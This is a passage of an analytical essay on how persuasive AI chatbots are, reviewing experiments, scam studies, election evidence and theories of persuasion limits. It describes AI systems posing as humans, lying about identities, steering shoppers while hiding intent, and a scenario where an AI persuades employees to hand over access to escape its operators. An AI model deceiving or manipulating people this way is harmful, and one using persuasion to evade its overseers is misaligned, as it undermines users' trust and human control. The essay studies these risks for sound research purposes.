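One commenter objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that if users sincerely believed a conscious being needed their help, posting on its behalf was misguided kindness. The commenter added that any explanation has to account for why users found that belief convincing. Lopez replied that a host's good intentions do not make a parasite harmless, and that the personas also encouraged users to feel important. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the comparison would predict. The commenter's point matters more for the question of vigilance, because calling the personas parasites does not explain why people believed what they were told.

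Some of them later stopped believing it. Lopez reports that this happened most often after a lie too blatant to accept, which suggests that some content vigilance remained even after months of flattery. The posts also became less frequent in August 2025, when OpenAI briefly retired GPT-4o, so some people may have recovered mainly because the persona was gone.

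## Persuasion outside paid studies

In late 2026, two writers pointed out how little sign there was of political campaigns or governments changing many minds with chatbots. We might expect to see this if chatbots can persuade people better than champion debaters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that success in studies has not carried over to the world. Linch, who takes a milder view, guesses that current AI is somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion of all kinds, with some notable exceptions. He guesses this because he gives more weight to AI's modest effects in the world than to experiments, though he also thinks experiments may not bring out everything the latest models can do.

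### Elections and influence operations

Tadepalli's main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending and lost heavily. He reasons that if AI had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations it described scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operators used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because no one else was replying.

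This evidence tells us little about chatbots. Political advertisements made with AI are still advertisements, which had small effects long before AI. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the spending. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and its first report concerned models from 2024 or earlier.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing for Nvidia's right to sell to China. Tadepalli also doubts that these accounts changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but people persuaded by a fake account would probably not know it. His argument covers only messages that present information and opinions. He grants that an AI controlling a platform could also influence people by changing what the platform recommends.

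### How few people reply

Chatbots that text voters are more like the chatbots in the experiments, but most people ignore them. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied. In Wisconsin, a group supporting judicial candidate Chris Taylor offered by text to answer undecided voters' questions about her record, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political runs such chatbots, describes a similar experience in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026).

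Researchers at Yale had little more success with a Facebook advertisement that promised people a dollar for discussing politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*.

| Approach | Sent or shown to | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about Chris Taylor | over 1.1 million people | over 10,000 replied | about 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | about 1% |
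| Facebook advertisement | 8,000 people | 73 exchanged at least two turns | 0.9% |

Santalucia also says that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, which could fit the table if each person receives several texts. Of those who respond, 10 to 20 percent exchange ten or more messages, and a few talk for hours. In the Facebook figure, many of the 7,927 people who did not talk with an AI probably scrolled past without noticing the offer, rather than refusing it.

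These response rates can explain why AI has had no visible effect on elections, even if chatbots persuade as well as they do in experiments. If 1.7 percent of targeted voters reply and each who replies moves by 10 points, the average shift among all targeted voters is only 0.17 points.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that studies should measure both steps of persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. In simplified form:

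people persuaded = people approached × share who engage × share of those who change their minds

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1 percent of them engage. If 14 percent of those change their minds, roughly the share newer chatbots achieved on the minimum wage, the campaign persuades 1,400 people. With the same response rate, a persuader that changed the mind of everyone who engaged would persuade 10,000. One that argued no better than today's chatbots but got 10 percent of people to engage would persuade 14,000.

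Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They also estimated that traditional methods were much easier to expand. They assumed that chatbots were about as persuasive as advertisements. More persuasive models should lower the cost, but they would not make more people willing to talk to a chatbot.

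Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli adds that people who take part in experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This point is less convincing, because willingness to do paid surveys is weak evidence of how firmly someone opposes, say, a higher pension age.

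### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who had not signed up for a study. The test took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a mark called a delta to comments that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers secretly used AI to comment on 1,061 posts (*Can AI Change Your View?*, 2025).

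For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of this method. In the generic version, the models received only the post. In the personalised version, they also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's earlier posts and comments. The third version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

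| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2 to 3% |

The personalised and generic comments did better than at least 96 percent of the forum's most experienced and successful users. As in the British experiments, personal data added little and training on successful examples did not help.

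The accounts also used false identities. One claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault and another a domestic violence counsellor, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. iAfrica reported that the researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum's moderators learned of it only afterwards. They told the users, called the experiment wrong and complained to the university. The researchers then decided not to publish, so other scientists have had no full paper to examine.

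Linch thinks the lies make the experiment more realistic, because someone using AI for harmful ends would lie too. That is a fair point about what a dishonest persuader could achieve, but the lies make it impossible to tell how much the arguments contributed. Readers could reasonably give extra weight to a counsellor's view of domestic violence, and they had no way to check that the counsellor was real. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the lies, the researchers would have needed to post similar comments without the invented identities.

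The experiment also had no human control group. The 3 percent is the average for everyone who chose to comment, many of whom may have made little effort, whereas each AI comment had been picked over 15 others. The researchers did not set aside some posts without an AI comment to see how often the people who wrote them would have changed their minds anyway.

They also discarded posts that were later deleted, which made up more than half of the total. This could have inflated the results if authors who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts. But even if none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the AI comments would have succeeded about 7 percent of the time, more than twice the human rate.

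A larger limitation is that the forum's users had asked for counterarguments. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people who have not agreed to take part in a study, but the AI didn't have to win these people's attention first. A delta also doesn't show how far someone's view moved or whether the change lasted.

### A week of messages from a stranger

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks or months, then talks them into a fraudulent investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff found victims and gained their trust through text messages. Senior staff then took over to get the money. All 34 insiders asked about AI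 said they used ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages and draft replies. None reported a fully automated scam, partly because forced labour was still cheaper.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the trust-building itself. They had 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that both partners were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It made typing errors, paused before replying, remembered earlier conversations and sometimes wrote first.

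Participants trusted the AI more (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of them, and the human partners persuaded 18 percent.

This is some of the only evidence on sustained contact, but it is weak. With 22 participants, the gap in compliance is about six people, and another ten people had dropped out. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may have found the AI's suggestion more useful. Real scammers have far more practice than the human partners had, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings.

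The participants' reactions to the AI's mistakes are more informative about vigilance. Some became suspicious when it knew too much, but nearly all of them decided it was human after all. When it forgot a name, they accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. When the researchers later revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers. The conversations must have contained usable clues that people did not recognize until they learned one partner was an AI.

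Asking the AI would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues asked models from three companies, all instructed to pose as human, questions such as "Are you a bot?", and no model identified itself as an AI. Posing as human may matter less in a political argument than in a friendship. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue about immigration, it was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

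### From opinion to action

Changing people's opinions is of limited use to a campaign unless they act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk with a chatbot for about seven minutes. For most of them, the chatbot argued for a real petition on a subject such as electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. A control group discussed something unrelated. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

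The chatbots raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also raised donations to the organisation by 8 pence on average. Participants could do a tedious clicking task to earn the organisation more money, but the chatbots raised the number of clicks by only 2.3 out of a possible 100. With the petition on child poverty excluded, the effect on clicks was too small to distinguish from zero.

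Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasive strategies in the second. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few combinations and strategies, and a true correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with the first.

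The effects of the individual strategies are stronger evidence of a difference between changing opinions and collecting signatures. Instructions to supply facts about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, where they still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. A model free to combine all the strategies added 23.7.

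The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but the signatures they gained came mainly from existing supporters. These supporters did not need to accept a new claim, so they had little to check with content vigilance. A persuader can therefore change what people do by finding those who already agree and prompting them to act. Because turnout also matters in elections, the 2026 contests over policy opinions may be a poor guide to which persuader would win one.

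### Choosing what to buy

Sellers have an obvious motive to persuade, which should put buyers on their guard. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people who often read e-books chose one to receive after the study. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, and others asked a chatbot for recommendations.

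Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
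| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choices would have produced 20 percent, so active persuasion had a large effect and the order of the books had little. The warning and labels reduced the effect by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Hiding the intent made the chatbot harder to catch but less effective, presumably because it could not push as hard. A seller would have to weigh immediate sales against the risk that customers notice the persuasion and stop trusting the chatbot.

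Before learning about the sponsorship, participants could give up their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no clear difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But about two thirds of participants took the dollar, so most may have cared little which book they got and had little reason to resist a recommendation.

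The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. Among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or about one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share fell by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. The drop in the chatbot group suggests that some people object once they know how a seller has influenced them, though those who still kept their book may have liked it anyway.

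### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

Participants had very little at stake in the petitions, small donations and free books. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to decisions about vaccination or diet. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, even 10 cents a question made people somewhat more cautious about AI advice.

Participants in the petition experiments also received a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4, which they could donate. The chatbots increased donations by about 5 percent of the bonus on average. For the £2 and £4 bonuses, the increase was 12 pence, or about 4 percent. The increase was therefore almost as large a share of the bonus when people had more to give, but even £4 is a small sum.

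Romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so high stakes do not reliably protect people. Scammers make the stakes look low at first. They spend weeks on friendly conversation that costs the victim nothing, then show false profits on a small investment and often let the victim withdraw real money. By the time they ask for a large sum, the victim has seemingly good evidence that they can be trusted. Higher stakes probably make people more careful when they can see what they might lose, but no experiment has tested AI persuasion on decisions with stakes close to this high.

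### Protections that do not depend on vigilance

Much of what limits AI persuasion outside studies has little to do with how well people judge what they hear. People miss most messages, refuse some conversations and also hear from competing persuaders. A persuader may also lack access to the best models or to the people it wants to reach.

Ignoring strangers is a strong protection against them, because even a brilliant argument has no effect on someone who never reads it. A better persuader could write more inviting first messages, but it would compete with others doing the same. It would gain much more by working through a service that people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers use generative AI to research products. These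 people start the conversations themselves, as did the users who reported delusions after long exchanges with chatbots.

A low response rate is less of an obstacle to scammers than to campaigns, because scammers need only a few victims. They send messages in bulk and quickly drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. If AI made each conversation almost free, they could spend weeks on the people they now drop.

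Being able to refuse to talk did not protect the Reddit users or Gressel's participants, because they did not know they were dealing with an AI. Nor did it protect most of Salvi's shoppers, who did not notice that the chatbot was steering them. A more capable system could presumably hide its purpose better. It could not persuade someone who had already decided not to talk to it, though it might try again under another name.

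Rival messages protect people best in public contests, where each side can answer the other. If both sides use equally good models, their effects may largely cancel out, although both could still misinform voters. The protection is weaker if one side has a much better model or persuades people in private, where opponents don't know what to answer. A capable persuader could also prepare its listeners for the other side's arguments.

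Developers can limit access by refusing requests or closing accounts, but so far these measures have prevented little persuasion. When Chen and colleagues compared newer chatbots with a campaign video, the chatbots followed the instruction to persuade in every conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested three companies' content filters on simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters correctly identified none of them, because friendly messages contain nothing obviously harmful. People can also download some models and run them without company supervision.

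Many of these protections depend on the persuader having to reach many strangers. Tadepalli mentions a different worry, that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own. It might need to persuade only a few people, such as employees who can give it money or access to other systems. If they already work with the AI every day, it has their attention, they have little reason to refuse to talk to it, and there may be no rival to counter its arguments.

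## Arguments about how far a machine could exceed the best human persuaders

Chatbots can already beat champion debaters in typed arguments, but people disagree about how much better a machine could become. Most of their arguments are informal, because nobody knows the largest effect any persuader could have on a given audience under given conditions. Economists have worked out this limit exactly, but only for an idealised listener.

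### A limit for perfectly rational listeners

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor must report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what he chose and why.

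Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
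| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Her average belief is still the 30 percent she started with, because she ends up 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40 (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%). She should not expect any investigation to change her average belief. If she could expect the evidence to make her more confident of guilt on average, she should be more confident already. The prosecutor gains because she would have acquitted the 40 cleared defendants anyway, so making her certain of their innocence loses him no convictions.

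This gives a general limit. Suppose the listener starts with belief p and acts only if her belief reaches a threshold t. If the evidence gets her to act in a share c of cases, those cases alone contribute at least c × t to her average belief, which must still equal p. So

c ≤ p ÷ t

The prosecutor can persuade the judge to convict in 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 percent, of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating, including lying, would get more convictions from her. She loses nothing by listening, since she gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, the same number as if she acquitted everyone.

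A more cautious listener is harder to persuade. Robertson extends the example to a judge who particularly dislikes convicting the innocent. If a wrongful conviction is twice as bad for her as a correct verdict is good, and a wrongful acquittal is neither good nor bad, she convicts only when she is at least 75 percent sure of guilt, so the prosecutor can get at most 40 convictions.

As Kamenica (2019) explains in a review of the theory, these limits apply to listeners who understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally. Someone talking with a chatbot seldom knows what it has left out. Real people also fall measurably short of the ideal. In theory, no persuader can raise a rational listener's average belief in something false. The judge ends up 50 percent sure that 30 of the 70 innocent defendants are guilty and certain that the other 40 are innocent, so her average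 belief in their guilt falls to about 21 percent. Yet when Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories, most of them false, average belief rose by 13.6 points. The participants must have misjudged how the model chose its material or given that material too much weight.

The theory also leaves out much of what people call persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the listener's goals are fixed and that the persuader cannot change what the listener stands to gain. A real persuader can offer favours or influence someone's emotions and loyalties. The theory also requires a list of all the ways the world might be. One participant in a discussion of a post by Tadepalli, which applied the theory to persuasive AI, expected such a list to be practically impossible to write in most cases. The limit, which is exact for the judge, is therefore not guaranteed to hold for real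 listeners.

### Reasons to expect a large lead

The best human persuader on record is not necessarily the best persuader possible. Humans already differ a good deal in how persuasive they are. In the 2026 contests, coached debaters had about twice the effect of ordinary participants.

History seems to show much larger differences between persuaders, because a few people have built mass movements from almost nothing. A sceptic may grant that a machine could match a successful cult leader but doubt that it could win over people who dislike cults. The usual reply is that some leaders, whom we call statesmen or prophets rather than cult leaders, have won over such people.

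This reply is weaker than it looks, since we know of these leaders only because they succeeded. Many others with similar ambitions failed, and those who succeeded often rose to power during a war or an economic collapse. Few of them repeated their success in a different country or period, so their careers don't show how much of it was due to skill and how much to circumstance. But a machine could make many attempts in many places and wait for favourable conditions, so it would depend less on luck than any one person does.

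A machine could also start by imitating the best human persuaders and then add abilities they lack. It could know more, never lose its temper, take as long as it needed to plan a reply, and rehearse the conversation against a simulated version of the listener. Greater knowledge and speed already seem to explain much of AI's lead in typed debates. The value of rehearsal is less certain, because it depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real person, and the simulated listeners in current research have serious faults.

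Knowledge of the listener might matter most if different people respond to different persuaders. Suppose five speakers each persuade a different tenth of an audience. A machine that could imitate all five and choose the right one for each listener would persuade half. The evidence so far is against this idea, since personal data added little in the 2025 British experiments. But those experiments used only a few facts about each person. An assistant that has read someone's messages for years would know far more, and nobody has tested whether that would make it more persuasive.

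### Persuasion by offering good deals

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that a machine could be extremely persuasive without deceiving anyone. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. A machine that was very good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the other person could therefore persuade people honestly. Binder thinks honest persuasion sets a minimum for what AI could achieve, and that for a sufficiently intelligent system even this minimum would probably be far beyond human ability.

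His main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate in the 1950s. Johnson became leader of the Senate Democrats when the post had little formal power and his two predecessors had lost their seats. Senators received committee places largely by seniority, so many had places they did not particularly want. Johnson treated all 203 committee places as possible trades and persuaded senators to exchange them. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they knew he could get them what they wanted.

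A machine could do this on a much larger scale. Among 100 people there are 4,950 pairs who might trade with each other, and among a million people there are about 500 billion. There are even more possible exchanges among three or more people. Finding the good exchanges requires knowing what each person wants, which a machine that talks with millions of people might learn.

Epistemic vigilance offers little protection here because there is no falsehood to detect. Binder worries that everyone may gain from their own deal yet wish the machine had not become so powerful. A person who refuses gives up the deal's whole benefit but hardly reduces the machine's power, since others will accept. Competing machines might offer better terms and so limit what any one of them gains. But Binder notes that the machine that finds the best deals could use its gains to find even better ones and pull further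 ahead.

This argument sets a high minimum for how persuasive a machine could be, partly because it counts bargaining as persuasion. Johnson changed what senators stood to gain, which the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example cannot do. His success is good evidence that a skilled broker can gain power over people who distrust him, but it is weak evidence about how easily a machine could make people believe something false.

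*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people wrongly imagine a persuasive AI as a salesman, when trusting it will usually be in their interest. The danger, according to the post, is that they won't notice or investigate the occasional piece of bad advice. Jones and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale, in which an adviser that had been right four times in a row convinced nearly everyone of a false answer to the next question.

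### Reasons to expect a small lead

Humans have been persuading each other for as long as they have had language, and those who did it well probably gained allies, mates and status. Natural selection therefore favored skill at persuasion, but not skill at advanced mathematics. If so, the best human persuaders may be much closer to the limit of what is possible than the best mathematicians are, and machines may surpass people by a smaller margin in persuasion than in mathematics.

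Selection does not bring an ability to its physical limit. Cheetahs evolved to run fast, but a car is faster because it does not depend on muscles. Human persuaders are similarly limited by how fast they think and type, and by how much they can remember. The slowing experiment of 2026 fits this comparison, because AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers held it to a debater's speed and message length. Perhaps people are close to the limit for short, slow messages, and AI won because it could write more, and faster, than a person can. Or perhaps the models of 2026 were no better than debaters at choosing their words, and later models will be.

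If speed is the machine's main advantage, the listener's reading speed soon limits it. The AI's replies in the first 2026 contest averaged 294 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 74 seconds for each, or a little over seven minutes for the six replies in a typical 14-minute conversation. If the machine wrote twice as much, reading would take up the whole conversation and leave the listener no time to answer. Any larger gain would have to come from longer conversations or better replies.

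Training may also be harder for persuasion than for mathematics, because a program can check a proof in seconds but nobody can quickly check whether a reply has permanently changed someone's mind. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a test of whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them, and thinks it is a bad sign that AI persuasion has not shown up in the world. But some forms of persuasion produce quick feedback. Meta used clicks to train a model that writes advertisements, and an online seller can see within minutes whether a customer has bought something. Machines might therefore improve faster at selling than at changing political or religious convictions.

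Skill also makes less difference where luck matters more. The best chess players beat ordinary players almost every time, but even an excellent salesperson loses most sales, and finding the right customers may matter more than the pitch. This suggests that no persuader could reliably succeed with a particular person. It is less reassuring about large groups, because a machine that makes a million attempts can persuade many more people with a small improvement in its success rate, and can also get better at finding the right people.

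### Requests that no argument can carry

On the Effective Altruism Forum, trevor1 proposed that a superintelligence could find a message of roughly 50 to 200 words that would convince more than 30 percent of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important. One commenter doubted this because millions of people already compete to write influential short messages, so the best ones are probably close to the limit. But the commenter thought that a message written for one person might have extreme effects, such as making them abandon a career.

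Another commenter disagreed even about tailored messages, arguing that a machine has limited time to search through possible messages and an imperfect picture of the person it is writing to. The commenter expected that an AI could sell them a $50 product, but could not imagine it talking anyone into violence against a loved one.

The formula from the prosecutor example shows why it is so hard to get someone to agree to such a request. Suppose someone gives an action a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and would do it only if 99 percent sure. A persuader could then succeed in at most 0.001 ÷ 0.99 of cases, or about one in a thousand. Spreading the persuasion over months would not help against a perfectly rational listener, because the limit applies to the whole series of messages.

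Real people are easier to lead step by step, which is how romance-baiting scams work. A dangerous request may also look harmless. An employee who would never help a machine escape its operators' control might still give it a password to fix what looks like an urgent fault. The forum comment is persuasive about a single short message that asks for something terrible, but much less so about a long relationship or a disguised request.

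Tadepalli doubts that skill in argument gives a machine much influence, mainly because people can stop listening. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that evolution should have made people hard to talk into important changes of behaviour through short interactions with someone they do not trust, since anyone so easily led would have been exploited. But it points out that human persuaders have little time for personal conversation, and that friends and partners probably influence people far more than campaigns do. If people spend a lot of time talking with AI systems, those systems could have a very large effect on opinion even if they are no better at persuasion than humans.

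### A middle position

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has warned of "hyper-persuasion", in which AI becomes far more persuasive than humans and causes serious political and social problems. Robin McKenna, in the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, considers this warning alarmist but also rejects the opposite view, that AI will add little to existing methods of mass persuasion.

McKenna argues against Floridi partly by appealing to human vigilance. Like Mercier, McKenna thinks vigilance explains why advertising and propaganda have small effects. McKenna adds that it may make persuasion so difficult that even unforeseen technology will not help much.

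McKenna's claim that AI is only about as persuasive as humans rests on experiments with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3. The 2026 contests supersede those experiments, at least for typed conversations about policy. The machines' lead of about 4 percentage points over coached debaters weakens the suggestion that vigilance limits them to roughly the human level, though it falls short of "hyper-persuasion".

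The rest of McKenna's argument does not depend on that suggestion. Few actors have both the money and the technology to build a persuasive system, but any that do can use it on a huge number of people at once. These few might therefore come to dominate what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. McKenna raises this worry even for systems that offer only real evidence for conclusions their owners believe. The public might then hear good arguments, but mostly for the conclusions a few companies or governments prefer.

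Floridi and McKenna may disagree less than they seem to. In the 2026 contests, AI appeared to win mainly by supplying more information in the same amount of time, so producing more arguments can itself make a persuader more effective within a single conversation.

### What counts as superhuman

Much of the dispute comes from people using "superhuman" for different abilities. Tadepalli writes that AI is superhuman at persuasion "on paper", because it beat experts in the 2026 contests. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, places AI well within the human range based on the same results. They disagree mainly about the word, since both agree that AI has had little visible effect in the world.

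Linch calls a system a superhuman persuader only if it is meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions. His examples of the best humans include Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. He adds that such a system would not need a hypnotic phrase or some other input that hijacks the mind. Sceptics who call superhuman persuasion impossible are often thinking of something like that.

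| Meaning of "superhuman" | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Better than experts at one persuasive task | AI has done this in typed policy debates and small charity appeals |
| Clearly better than the best humans at several kinds of persuasion | No system has shown this, and no known limit rules it out |
| Able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything | No evidence suggests this, and it would be impossible with rational listeners |

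Most of the arguments for a small lead count heavily against the last meaning and only slightly against the one before it. A machine might be unable to talk a devoted parent into violence and still be a better diplomat than Zhou.

How far a machine could exceed the best human persuaders also depends on which methods count as persuasion. If bribery and blackmail count, a machine with enough money or secrets could be very persuasive without any skill in conversation. Linch excludes crude threats and payments, but he includes lying, misleading selections of true facts, building relationships, and changing what people think others will do, as when officers join a coup because they believe all the others will. Short conversations with strangers test hardly any of these methods.

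### Linch's forecast

Linch thinks AI persuasion could far exceed the best human persuaders and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future, although he gives no date or probability. He places the AI systems of mid-2026 between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings, but much lower in the world at large. One reason for the lower estimate is that people whose jobs depend on persuasion seem to use language models about as much as other office workers do. Software engineers use them far more, and he would expect similar enthusiasm among salespeople if the models were as good at many parts of their work.

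This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Companies may hesitate to let a chatbot speak for them, even if it would sell more, because of legal risk or because customers prefer a person. Sales and diplomacy also depend on reputation and personal contacts, which a new system lacks however well it argues.

Linch wrote most of the article before new evidence in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In a note, he says he now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The order matters because a machine already better than people at research might have other ways to gain influence, while one better only at persuasion would have to work through people.

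### How much a slight advantage could achieve

A machine might not need to be much more persuasive than a person to have great influence. Suppose a good human campaigner holds 10,000 conversations in his career and persuades 5 percent of the people he talks with, or 500 people. A machine that talks with 100 million people and persuades 6 percent of them persuades 6 million. At the campaigner's success rate it would still have persuaded 5 million, so most of its advantage comes from the number of conversations.

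People who change their minds may then persuade others. If each convert goes on to persuade r others on average, and they do the same, the total is the original number multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − r)

The total is twice the original number when r is 0.5, five times when r is 0.8, and ten times when r is 0.9. A slight improvement in how well an idea spreads can therefore double its reach. If r reaches 1, the idea keeps spreading until new people start to run out.

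We do not know what r would be for ideas that people pick up from chatbots, but it may be low for disreputable ones. In the conspiracy experiments, people whose belief in a theory had grown stronger were still reluctant to post in support of it. Attitude changes also fade, so a persuader would have to keep renewing them.

Rivals with equally good systems would also limit a persuasive machine's influence. A slight advantage in persuasion is most dangerous without such rivals, for instance if one company's assistant talks with much of the population every day and favors the same side in every conversation. Each user might notice only a reasonable opinion from a helpful source, and human campaigners could not hold enough conversations to offset the effect.

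## What the experiments can and cannot show about an upper limit

Every experiment on persuasion tests particular persuaders on a particular audience. No experiment can measure the upper limit directly, because nobody can test every possible persuader. We can still learn something about the limit by comparing experiments that used very different methods.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of the experiments so far involved a single conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an assistant over several weeks. They built the assistant and paid registered voters in three American states to have at least ten conversations a week with it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they gave 1,422 randomly chosen participants a version with private instructions to argue against their opinion of universal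 basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to add a sentence or two when the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted people's views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.49 (about 12 points).

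The covert assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of people never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more opportunities. A typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation. People still rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it, by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation in each case. They had some warning, because the consent form mentioned that they might see persuasive information.

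### The cases side by side

The table compares this experiment with the main earlier cases. "Not tested" in the fifth column means the researchers did not compare honest and dishonest versions.

| Persuader | Audience | Duration | Outcome | Lying allowed | What was optimised | What persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign advertisements, 2016 | 34,000 Americans | One or two advertisements | About 1 point on candidate ratings | Not tested | Nothing by the researchers | Little, in similar studies |
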